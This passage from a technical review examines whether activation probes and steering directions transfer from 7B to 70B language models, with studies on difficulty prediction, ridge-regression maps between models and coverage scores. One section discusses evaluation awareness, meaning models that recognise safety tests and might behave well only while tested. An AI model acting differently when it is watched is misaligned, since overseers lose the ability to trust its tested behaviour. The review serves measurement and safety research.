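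On the same dataset, the same recipe at layer 20 lowered the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.109, so the probe ranked most of the pairs backwards. Choosing too high a layer does little harm to the truth probe on Qwen2.5-72B, but on unfamiliar data a layer at the wrong depth can reverse the probe's answers, and a validation set drawn from the training distribution may not reveal this. The layer sweep on the larger model should therefore include at least one dataset not used to train the probe.

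## Predicting a model's behaviour from its activations

Behaviour predictors are harder to compare across model sizes than truth probes, because their labels change along with the activations. A behaviour predictor forecasts what the model itself will do, such as whether it will answer a question correctly. Researchers get the labels by running the model and grading its answers, so a question that the 7B model fails and the 70B model passes has a different label at each size. A truth probe predicts a property of the text, so a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is labelled true for both models.

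### An example with invented numbers

Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the 7B model gets 50% right and the 70B model 80%. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | 70B right | 70B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B right | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| 7B wrong | 340 | 160 | 500 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 7B model gets 500 of the 1,000 questions wrong. The 70B model gets 200 wrong, including 40 that the 7B model got right. It therefore correctly answers 340 of the questions that the 7B model got wrong, and the two models' labels differ on 340 + 40 = 380 questions. A perfect predictor of the 7B model's success would be wrong about the 70B model 38% of the time, while assuming that the 70B model always answers correctly would be wrong only 20% of the time.

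Training a new predictor on the 70B model's own answers corrects the labels, but the change in base rate (the share of questions the model gets right) still affects some scores. Suppose the two models have equally good predictors, each of which correctly identifies 90% of the answers that will be right and 60% of those that will be wrong.

| | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers recognised | 450 of 500 | 720 of 800 |
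| Wrong answers recognised | 300 of 500 | 120 of 200 |
| Predictor's accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "right" | 50% | 80% |
| Warnings that are correct | 300 of 350 (86%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |

AUROC compares one right answer with one wrong answer at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The value of 0.86 is based on the assumption that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Accuracy rises by nine points although the predictor is no better, while the predictor's lead over always predicting "right" shrinks from 25 points to 4. The predictor is less useful for catching mistakes at 70B because 40% of its warnings are false alarms.

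AUROC can still change if the larger model's remaining mistakes are of a different kind. The model may have stopped failing on the questions that were easiest to flag, such as those about obscure people. Its remaining mistakes would then be harder to distinguish from its correct answers, and AUROC would fall.

### Human and model difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) made the widest comparison of model sizes in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, training linear probes on 60 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters to predict how hard a problem is. Two of their datasets base difficulty ratings on human results, in the AMC school mathematics contest and on the programming site Codeforces. The third, GSM8K, contains mathematical word problems rated by how well the models on a public leaderboard solved them. The scores below are rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty, where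 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Models | AMC (human) | Codeforces (human) | GSM8K (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base, 8B → 70B | 0.860 → 0.868 | 0.624 → 0.649 | 0.489 → 0.526 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, 8B → 70B | 0.864 → 0.874 | 0.757 → 0.811 | 0.549 → 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B → 72B | 0.847 → 0.880 | 0.629 → 0.698 | 0.522 → 0.527 |

Probes on the larger model do better in all nine comparisons, though often only slightly. With 500 problems per dataset, a correlation near 0.87 has a sampling error of about 0.01, so the Llama gains on AMC may be noise. Instruction tuning can matter more than size. On Codeforces, the probe for the tuned 8B Llama model outperforms the probe for the 70B base model by 0.11.

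Across all their models, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the gap between the correlation ρ and a perfect score:

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α)

The gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is 0.066 for Codeforces, 0.045 for AMC and 0.020 for GSM8K. A tenfold increase in size therefore closes 14%, 10% and 5% of the gap, respectively. The paper concludes that human difficulty becomes clearer with size and model difficulty barely does. The Qwen pair fits this, with 22% of the gap closing on AMC and 1% on GSM8K, but in both Llama pairs 6% or 7% of the gap closes on each of these two benchmarks. The power law also fits the GSM8K scores poorly, explaining only 12% of their variation.

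These results are also weaker evidence about behaviour than the phrase "model difficulty" suggests. The GSM8K ratings come from the leaderboard models, so a problem has the same label whether the probe reads a 7B or a 70B model. The human and model ratings are also for different problems.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided both complications by having each model attempt the AMC problems several times and using its own success rate as the label. Probes still predicted human difficulty better than the model's success rate. On the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty, but 0.64 at both sizes for the model's success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at its lowest reasoning setting, they were 0.84 and 0.58. The 20B model's labels are noisier because it made five attempts per problem, while the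 Qwen models made 50, so the lower correlation of 0.58 may not be an effect of size.

### Correct answers and hallucinations

GPT-OSS-20B has three reasoning settings, which can change its accuracy without changing its size. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each setting on activations from before the model starts its answer. Each probe predicts whether the model's most common answer in five attempts will be correct.

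| Reasoning setting | Maths problems solved | Probe AUROC | AUROC from the question's words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The drop in AUROC can't come from the base rate alone, so the remaining mistakes must be harder to predict, probably in part because success now depends more on reasoning that happens after the probe reads the activations. A small neural network trained on the same activations still scored 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the signal may remain in a form that a linear probe can't use. Similarly, a linear probe could predict success less well for a more accurate 70B model than for a 7B model, even if the 70B model's activations contain just as much information about whether it will succeed.

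Only one of these studies tested at 70B whether activations predict the model's own success, and the signal was strongest in its largest model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used six models from 7B to 70B in *No Answer Needed*. They ran each model on trivia questions and used its activations at each question's last token to compute a difference-of-means direction between the questions it got right and those it got wrong. They then tested this direction on questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and arithmetic, and on GSM8K. A confident wrong answer to a trivia question is a simple kind of hallucination, so the results are also relevant to predicting hallucinations.

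Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained baseline classifiers on only an embedding of the question's text. These did slightly better than the direction on new trivia questions, but worse on the other factual topics. On the medals questions, only the 70B model's direction beat the best baseline by a sizeable margin. Finding a good direction also took fewer labelled questions in larger models. The direction from trivia was close to useless on GSM8K at every model size, but Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted success at mathematics much better after training on mathematics problems.

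Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which the models have middling accuracy, so a shortage of mistakes is less of a problem. But there is little evidence for an effect of size, because their only 70B model is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the nearest smaller relative they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, comes from an earlier release. The difference between the two may come from training as well as size.

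### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test could behave well only during the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for such recognition in 15 models from 0.27B to 70B. For each model, they computed a direction in its activations from 203 examples of test and deployment prompts, then used it to classify 400 other prompts as test or deployment. They report that AUROC's distance from 0.5 grows with model size as a power law.

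That law has little support near 70B, because Llama-3.1-70B is the only model of that size and the next largest has 27B parameters. Using the distance from 0.5 also means that a probe counts as successful if it ranks the prompts backwards. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because its results were unusual and other benchmarks had reportedly leaked into its training data. In their appendix, Qwen2.5's scores don't rise with model size.

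Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, re-examined Qwen2.5 and found no sign that it had memorised these 400 prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or real use. These are the results for the larger Qwen models and Gemma 2.

| Model | Best probe's AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Model's own answers correct |
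|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

Neither family follows a rising curve. Matching layers by relative depth also fails badly, since it pairs the 7B model's best layer with about layer 36 of the 32B model, whose best layer is layer 2.

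The early peaks also make it doubtful that the probe detects awareness. Manek reads the residual stream as it enters each layer, so the best result for the 14B model appears to come from the token embeddings, before attention has combined information from different words. The score averages over all the tokens in the prompt, so it is a kind of weighted word count, and a probe can apparently separate the two kinds of prompt by vocabulary alone.

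In both studies, the labels describe the prompt, not the model's behaviour, so the probes don't strictly predict behaviour. Manek's direct questions do measure behaviour, but how well a model answers them doesn't match how well its probe does. The 3B Qwen model has the best probe in the table but answers slightly worse than chance. Neither study tested whether a probe can predict which models behave differently when tested, or which prompts lead them to.

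### What a probe can decode and what the model outputs

A probe can often recover a correct answer that the model doesn't give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option that the model would choose. The first was right more often than the model. Only the second predicts behaviour. It forecast the model's choices, including the wrong ones, often with more than 90% accuracy.

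Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied the gap between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model outputs, using Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters. Each prompt pairs six names with six tasks, adds some filler, and asks for the task of one name. The pairs are new each time, so the model can't rely on memorised facts. They trained a new probe on the middle layer at each training checkpoint.

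By the end of training, probes on the 160M and 410M models did little or no better than the 17% expected from guessing among the six tasks, while probes on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models reached between 65% and 71%. Accuracy rose sharply between 410M and 1B but barely changed from there to 6.9B. In a related test, the fully trained 1.4B and 6.9B models both named the right task only about 32% of the time, so the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' own didn't close with size. It is unknown whether the same holds between 7B and 70B.

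A probe could be right on all of a model's mistakes even though the output scores contain the same information. Its success wouldn't necessarily mean that the model has the answer and loses it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose that a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always answers A, so it is wrong whenever B is correct, but the right answer can always be worked out from B's score.

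To check for a real loss, they trained one classifier on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its output scores. The activations gave no detectable advantage on 193 mistakes by the fully trained model. This is weak evidence that nothing was lost, since the classifiers identified the right task only 14% and 18% of the time.

Disagreement between a probe and the model can help to predict the model's mistakes. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this on 16 models from 410M to 14B parameters. It scored each answer by the probe's confidence, and made the score negative when the probe and the model disagreed. This score detected mistakes better than the model's own confidence, by an average of 0.079 in AUROC. Its advantage over a simpler measure, how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was only 0.025, which was within the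 margin of error. The simpler measure is the better one to try first at 70B, because it doesn't need activations.

Studying this gap in larger models also requires harder tasks. With eight pairs per prompt, Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of questions correctly, leaving about four mistakes in a test set of 200. Ravulapalli and colleagues considered these too few to report the probe's accuracy on them. A 70B model would probably need longer lists or more filler, and a comparison with a 7B model would then have to use the harder task for both models.

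Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, found another difference between small and large Pythia models. Xu took the 100 directions in the residual stream to which the output layer responds most strongly and tested whether they preserve the distances between texts better than 100 random directions do. They did worse than the random directions in many late layers of the 160M and 410M models, but better throughout the intermediate layers of models from 1B to 6.9B.

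Removing a few dominant directions from the activations restored the pattern in the 160M and 410M models, so the structure was still there. Xu attributes the difference between models to width, with the change occurring between widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The 7B and 70B Llama and Qwen models are all wider than that, so this result gives no reason to expect a difference between the two sizes. The study also didn't test a behaviour predictor, and its largest model had 6.9B parameters.

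### Refitting, thresholds and the choice of layer

Very few studies test 70B models, and those that do differ in what they predict. In the table below, "refitted" means the researchers built a new probe or direction for each model.

| Study | Largest model | Label belongs to | Predictor | Threshold | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and Russell | 72B | Problem | Refitted | None | Best in cross-validation |
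| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 20B | Problem or model | Refitted | None for the scores above | Best in cross-validation |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | 70B | Model | Refitted | None | Best on separate trivia questions |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 70B | Prompt | Refitted | Reset for each model | Best on the test prompts |
| Manek | 32B | Prompt | Refitted | None | Best on the test prompts |
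| Ravulapalli and Chadha | 13B | Prompt | Refitted | None | Middle layer for Pythia |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | 14B | Prompt; model for detecting mistakes | Refitted | None | Best on validation data |

None of these studies applied a threshold set on a smaller model to a larger one, so they don't show how well a warning system tuned at 7B would work at 70B. Refitting can matter even when the model's size stays the same. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a new probe on each successive version of a 7B model as it learned to code, and probe accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792. When they trained a probe once at the start and left it unchanged, its accuracy fell to 0.714.

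The evidence for matching layers by relative depth is mixed. Lugoloobi and Russell found that the best layer for predicting Codeforces difficulty was 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 42 of 80 in the 70B model, two layers after the proportional match at layer 40. For AMC difficulty, the best layer was 61 of 80 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but 38 of 80 in a 70B Llama model trained further for reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that accuracy levels off around the middle of each model and usually peaks in the second half. They sampled every second layer in the small models and every fourth in the large ones, which is too coarse to detect a shift of two or three layers.

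A better comparison would use a 7B and a 70B model from the same release and grade both on the same questions. It would report each model's base rate next to the AUROC, along with the result of a predictor that sees only the question. It could also compute AUROC separately for the questions that both models get right or both get wrong (620 of the 1,000 in the invented example). The labels for these questions are the same at both sizes, so any difference in AUROC must come from the predictors or the activations. The other 380 questions, on which the models' results differ, could be used to test whether each predictor follows its own model.

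## Carrying a probe or direction from one model to another

Refitting a probe on a larger model requires labels for that model. A researcher who already has a good probe or direction at 7B might prefer to reuse it at 70B, but can't do so directly because the larger model's residual stream is wider and its axes are unrelated to the smaller model's.

The researcher therefore needs a map between the two models' activation spaces. It can be fitted without labels, because any text run through both models gives a pair of activations that should correspond.

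### Fitting the map

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a layer in each model, normally at the same relative depth.
2. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts and save the residual stream at each prompt's last token. After subtracting each model's average, write the small model's activations as the rows of a matrix X, and the large model's as the rows of Y.
3. Find the matrix W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².
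4. Send the activations that define the small model's direction through the map, and rebuild the direction from the results. For a difference of means, this is the same as multiplying the direction by W.
5. Compare the carried direction with the large model's native one and with random directions of the same length.

Step 3 is ridge regression. Its first term measures the map's error in predicting the large model's activations, and its second keeps the entries of W small. For a map from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B model, W has 4,096 × 8,192 entries, about 34 million. Many matrices would fit only a few hundred prompts perfectly, and the second term selects one of them. Armstrong and colleagues choose λ by predicting each prompt's large-model activations with a map fitted on all the other prompts, which needs no labels either.

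One of the random controls should be a vector drawn in the small model and passed through the map. The map might turn almost any input into a direction the large model is sensitive to, and a random vector drawn directly in the large model wouldn't reveal this.

Probes require a slightly different calculation, as Sadeghi and Becker explain. A steering direction is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map. A probe's weights w score an activation, so to use them on the large model's activation h, one first has to translate h back into the small model's space with a reverse map B:

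w · (Bh + b) = (Bᵀw) · h + a constant

The carried probe is therefore Bᵀw, where B is a separate map fitted from the large model to the small one. A difference in scale between the models affects probes and displacements in opposite ways. If the large model stores a feature at three times the small model's scale, a displacement of 1 must become 3, but a probe weight of 1 must become 1/3 to give the same score.

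Sadeghi and Becker carried truthfulness and sentiment probes and steering directions between three models of 8B to 12B parameters, using maps fitted on neutral text. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria.

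### The 110-pair study

The largest test of this procedure is the study by Armstrong and colleagues that supplied the refusal results in earlier sections. They carried three tools between 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-72B. Each model can serve as the source for the other ten, which makes 110 ordered pairs.

- The **refusal direction** is the one from earlier sections, which makes a model decline harmless requests. They tested it on 64 of these.
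- The **correctness direction** comes from 50 multiple-choice questions. For each, they subtracted the mean activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the results. On a new question, the chosen answer is the one whose activation lies furthest along the direction. The test sets were ARC, which contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.
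- The **sentiment probe** is the difference in mean activation between 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

For the first two tools they measured recovery:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E is the share of harmless requests refused or of questions answered correctly, and E_0 is the same share without the tool. Llama-3.1-70B refuses 71% of harmless requests when steered with its own direction. If it refuses 2% without steering, the average across the models, a carried direction that raised its refusal rate to 36.5% would have a recovery of 50%.

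The ratio becomes unstable when the native tool has very little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore excluded targets whose own refusal direction raised refusals by less than 30 points, or whose own correctness direction raised accuracy by less than 5 points. This left 10 targets for refusal, 9 for ARC and all 11 for TruthfulQA.

They fitted their general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains, such as mathematics word problems and professional law. Other maps also used unlabelled task prompts, which are text of the kind the tool reads. These were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions for refusal, the candidate answers to 200 questions from each test set for correctness, and 256 reviews for sentiment. The first three columns of results show recovery, and the last shows the carried probe's accuracy. Native probes average 89.5%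 accuracy.

| Data used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts alone | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics word problems alone | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
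| General questions, with a random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The random directions have no useful effect, so the carried directions don't work just by disturbing the model. The correctness scores can fall below zero because E_0 is the accuracy of choosing the model's most probable answer, and a random direction does worse than that. The 16% for ARC has a confidence interval from −23% to 46%, so the general map may carry nothing there.

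That failure occurred even though 600 of the general questions come from ARC. Those prompts contain only the question, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. As well as matching the topic, the prompts therefore have to resemble the text that the tool will be applied to, up to the token where it is applied.

Armstrong and colleagues compared carried and native directions at one steering strength per target, the lowest at which the native direction makes the model refuse at least half of the harmless requests. A recovery of 102% at that strength doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. Across the whole range of strengths, recovery is 95% with task prompts and 67% without them, so the general map is somewhat better than its headline figure of 54% suggests, and the gap between the two maps is smaller.

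Fitting the map on prompts more relevant to the task fixes the problem, and refusal needs very few. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts added to the general questions, average recovery of refusal steering was 102%, and 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80%. The weakest run recovered 44%, so an unlucky sample of prompts can still give a poor result. ARC needs more data. Recovery of the ARC gain rose from 43% with ten questions per dataset to 88% with 200. Using a more flexible map doesn't fix the problem, since a nonlinear one fitted on the general questions also recovered 54% of refusal steering and only 27% of the ARC gain.

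### Results from 7B to 70B and beyond

When the map between models includes task prompts, the size gap makes almost no difference to refusal steering. A refusal direction carried from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-70B recovers 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction, and one carried the other way recovers 96%. Recovery is also the same within a model family as between families.

Eight of the 110 pairs go from a model of 7B to 9B parameters to one of 70B or 72B. Averaged over its ten sources, each large model recovers at least 97% of the native refusal effect. The weakest single run for any pair in the study recovered 67%, so each of the eight recovered at least that much. In one example from the paper, Llama-3.1-70B is steered with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B and asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. It lists three jobs as usual with the general map, but when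 the map includes task prompts it answers "I can't help with that information", the same answer it gives with its own direction.

Size matters more for correctness on ARC. Recovery tends to be higher when the source is larger than the target, so transfer from a smaller model to a larger one tends to work less well. With task prompts, the 1B and 1.5B sources recovered between −25% and 89%, while every source of at least 2.6B recovered 86% or more. The small sources may have had little useful signal to transfer. Llama-3.2-1B answers 34% of ARC questions correctly with its native correctness direction and 37% without it. On this evidence, a 7B model is large enough to be a source, but a 1B model may not be.

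Carrying a probe or direction between a base model and an instruction-tuned one also works fairly well. With task prompts, those for TruthfulQA and sentiment recover 93% to 101%, and the ARC direction recovers 61% to 92%. These averages include transfers from base models of 7B to 9B into both of the largest chat models. Armstrong and colleagues had no base models above 9B, so they did not test transfer into a 70B base model.

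With the general map, mean refusal recovery ranges from 12% when Qwen2.5-7B receives the direction to 81% when Gemma-2-2B does, so the overall average poorly predicts the result for any one pair of models.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested transfer to well beyond 70B parameters. The direction shortens a reasoning model's answers by making it less likely to recheck its work. Vitenko built it in Qwen3-1.7B and carried it to three larger Qwen3 models through ridge maps between layers at about 70% of each model's depth. The table shows the reduction in tokens generated on 400 mathematics questions, with negative numbers for answers that became longer.

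| Direction added | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried from the 1.7B model | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Random, through the same map | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5% |
| Difference of means built in the larger model | 26.7% | 25.9% | – |

(The random result for the 235B model comes from a separate set of development questions.) The savings are similar at each size partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each model to match the saving at 1.7B as closely as possible. The contrast with random directions is better evidence that the direction carries over. Accuracy on these questions fell by less than one point in all three larger models, but it fell by 3 to 6 points on harder competition problems, so the carried direction also removes some checks that the models need. The map may not be at fault, because the 1.7B model itself lost 7 points on the same problems.

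### Which layers to connect

Both studies connect layers at the same relative depth. This worked for most models, but Armstrong and colleagues had to move the refusal test in Qwen2.5-72B from half depth to three quarters, because the model's own (native) direction has no effect at layer 40. They discovered this by building the native direction, so their choice of layer relied on labels in the target model, as did their choice of steering strength, even though the carried direction didn't. Someone without a native direction could add the carried one at several depths and count how many harmless requests the model declines, which takes no labels.

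How well the map fits is a poor guide to which layers to use. The map's R² on the large model's activations is highest in early layers. For a map fitted on all nine domains, it falls from 0.62 at a quarter of the depth to 0.47 at half, 0.38 at three quarters and 0.34 at the last layer. Yet at a quarter of the depth, the native refusal direction barely works in several models. Early layers are easy to map, perhaps because they still hold mostly the words of the prompt, but a direction carried there may have nothing to act on. Vitenko's check on the 8B model also supports using later layers, since layers 22 to 30 of 36 gave similar savings and layer 18 was too weak.

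Another option is to combine several layers. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network that builds each layer of one model from a weighted mix of the other model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. They tested it on 42 ordered pairs of models from 1B to 8B. For maps from a smaller model to a larger one, it had a nearest-neighbour retrieval score of 0.808, compared with 0.686 when layers were matched by relative depth. The learned weights broadly follow relative depth but spread over neighbouring layers, and restricting each layer to one partner lowered every retrieval score.

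The learned mix of layers also worked better than relative depth for a probe that detects hallucinations. Sudakov and colleagues left the probe in the model where it was built and translated the other model's activations into that model's space. This is the reverse-map calculation above with a more flexible map. A mix of layers might help even more in an 80-layer model, where many neighbouring layers do similar work, but nobody has tried it at that size.

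### Why the map's prompts matter

Ridge regression can learn only from the ways in which its prompts differ. A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the consequence.

Suppose the small model's residual stream has two axes, the first for topic and the second for harmfulness. Four ordinary questions have the activations (3, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). The large model holds the same information with the axes swapped and harmfulness doubled, so (t, h) in the small model corresponds to (2h, t) in the large one.

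The small model's direction for harmfulness is (0, 1), and its true counterpart is (2, 0). But harmfulness is 0 in all four questions, so every map that handles topic correctly fits the data equally well, wherever it sends the harmfulness direction. Ridge regression penalises large entries in the map, so it sends (0, 1) to the zero vector, (0, 0).

Adding one harmful prompt at (0, 2) and one harmless prompt at (0, −2) makes the squared values along the second axis sum to 8. With λ = 1, the map now carries 8/(8 + 1) of the direction, giving (1.78, 0). This is slightly too short, but its orientation is exactly right, and the researcher sets the length separately.

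Real directions rarely lie on one axis. Suppose the small model's direction is (1, 1), a mixture of topic and harmfulness, and its counterpart in the large model is (2, 1). With only the four ordinary questions, the map carries over the topic part and drops the harmfulness part, giving (0, 0.95), which is 63 degrees from the right answer. This direction looks normal, and only a test of its effect would show that it represents the wrong thing. With the two extra prompts, the result is (1.78, 0.95), less than 2 degrees off.

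Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. If δ is the small model's direction, the score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Multiplying by S keeps the parts of δ along which the prompts vary a lot and shrinks the others toward zero. The score is therefore near 1 if the prompts vary a lot along the direction, and 0 if they never vary along it. In the example, adding the two prompts raises the score of (0, 1) from 0 to 0.89 and the score of (1, 1) from 0.67 to 0.92. Calculating the score requires no labels from the large model.

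Their Proposition 1 connects the score to the error. It assumes that, on the prompts used for the map and the tool, the large model's activations y are a linear function of the small model's activations x, plus noise ε that averages zero:

y = xA + b + ε

On average over the noise, the carried direction then differs from the native one by

−λ δ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹A

and the angle θ between the two averages satisfies

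sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖ ‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

In the first formula, the only systematic error is the part of the direction that the prompts don't cover. The second formula gives an upper limit on how far this error can turn the carried direction. κ is at least 1, and it is large when the true relation A shrinks this direction much more than others. For (1, 1) with the four ordinary questions, κ is 1.26 and the limit is 69 degrees, just above the actual 63.

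Because y is linear in x, the fitted W equals SA plus a term that averages to zero. On average, the carried direction is δSA and the native one is δA, so they differ by δ(I − S)A. Since I − S equals λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, the first formula follows. For the second, the squared lengths of the covered part δS and the uncovered part δ(I − S) add up to at most ‖δ‖², so the uncovered part can't be longer than ‖δ‖√(1 − c²).

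Armstrong and colleagues compared the score with recovery in more than 16,000 runs. The rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and the two correctness tests, and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs scoring at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those scoring below 0.8 recovered 4%. The general map scores 0.88 for refusal, and the task prompts raise this to 0.995.

The assumption of linearity also holds reasonably well. Separate maps fitted on groups of similar prompts predicted the target model's activations hardly better than a single map fitted on all prompts.

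Still, most of the correlation comes from comparing good maps with bad ones. When only the general map is used, the score is useless for ranking pairs of models on refusal (a correlation of −0.05). A researcher can use it to check whether the prompts are adequate, but not to choose which of several 7B models to carry a direction from. A single threshold also doesn't suit every probe or direction. The general map covers TruthfulQA's correctness direction less well (0.64) than the refusal direction, but recovers more of its effect (77%, against 54% for refusal).

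A different measurement helps in choosing the source. Armstrong and colleagues replaced the large model's activations on ordinary prompts with activations mapped from each source, and measured how much the large model's next-token probabilities changed. Carrying over the refusal direction from the source with the smallest change raised mean recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the source that turned out to be best would have given 80%.

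### Whether coverage explains the failures

Other researchers have had much less success in carrying tools between models. Poor coverage accounts for some of their results, though not all.

A map between two models' activations can fail on subjects other than the one it was fitted on. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps from five larger models (7B to 70B) to four smaller ones (1B to 3.8B). Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions but −3.83 on math word problems from GSM8K. For maps fitted on GSM8K, R² fell from 0.26 on GSM8K to −1.73 on TruthfulQA. A negative R² means that the map predicts worse than always guessing the average activation. Transfer between the two datasets failed in all 20 model pairs. They conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate subspaces, so each needs its own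 map.

The 110-pair study shows that one map can work across domains. A single map fitted on nine domains reached an R² of 0.47, almost the same as the 0.48 of nine specialised maps, but a map fitted on only eight of them scored −0.62 on the ninth. The maps in the earlier paper failed because they had to extrapolate to a domain missing from their data, and adding that domain removes the failure.

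R² is also an imperfect guide to whether a direction will carry over. It includes errors in the mean of a domain's activations, but these errors cancel out when a direction is computed by subtracting one mean from another. In the earlier paper, Armstrong and colleagues also used mapped activations to correct the smaller models' wrong answers, and R² was almost uncorrelated with how often this worked (−0.07).

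Coverage explains much less of the results in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four models of 1B to 3B parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. The difference in mean activation between the tuned and original versions gives a direction, and subtracting it should make these code insertions less frequent. Six of the 12 directions carried between models had this effect, each removing code from between 13 and 46 of 115 answers. But random directions of the same length, or directions at right angles to the carried one, worked about as well.

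Syed fitted the maps on activations from 115 prompts, very few for spaces of more than 1,500 dimensions. This low coverage could explain why a carried direction is no better than a random one, but not why random directions worked. When Syed tested each model's own direction, random vectors of matching length changed at most two answers in three of the four models. The random vectors in the two tests differ mainly in length, so the carried directions were probably much longer than the models' own, long enough for almost any vector of that length to disturb the output. Syed suggests instead that the models are sensitive to disturbances near the misalignment direction.

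The behaviour may also be too easy to change. Almost any disruption could reduce stray code, whereas a random push is unlikely to make a model politely decline a harmless request. A fair test of coverage would repeat Syed's experiment with carried and native directions of equal length and add more prompts of the relevant kind to the map.

Agarwal's study of cross-architecture steering (2026) can't settle the question. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal carried concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models and counted how often steering had the intended effect. The rate was 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for native ones and 65.7% for the baseline. The carried directions' advantage isn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). The native rate is only 2.3 points above the baseline, so recovery would be an implausible 230%. A target with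 such a weak native effect wouldn't have met the criteria of the 110-pair study.

Agarwal also reports that transfer works less well in models below about 1.7B. Armstrong and colleagues didn't find this for refusal, where their 1B and 1.5B target models recovered 97% and 102% with task prompts.

A result on languages fits the coverage account better, though nobody has tested that account directly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) carried language-steering directions between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For Bulgarian and English, it reports an accuracy of 31% with the 2B model's own direction and 1% with the direction from the 9B model. For Czech, the figures are 42% and 2%. Directions for languages that are common in web text carried over better. If the data used to fit the map contained little Bulgarian, they would have varied little along the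 Bulgarian direction. Refitting the map with some unlabelled Bulgarian text would be an easy way to check.

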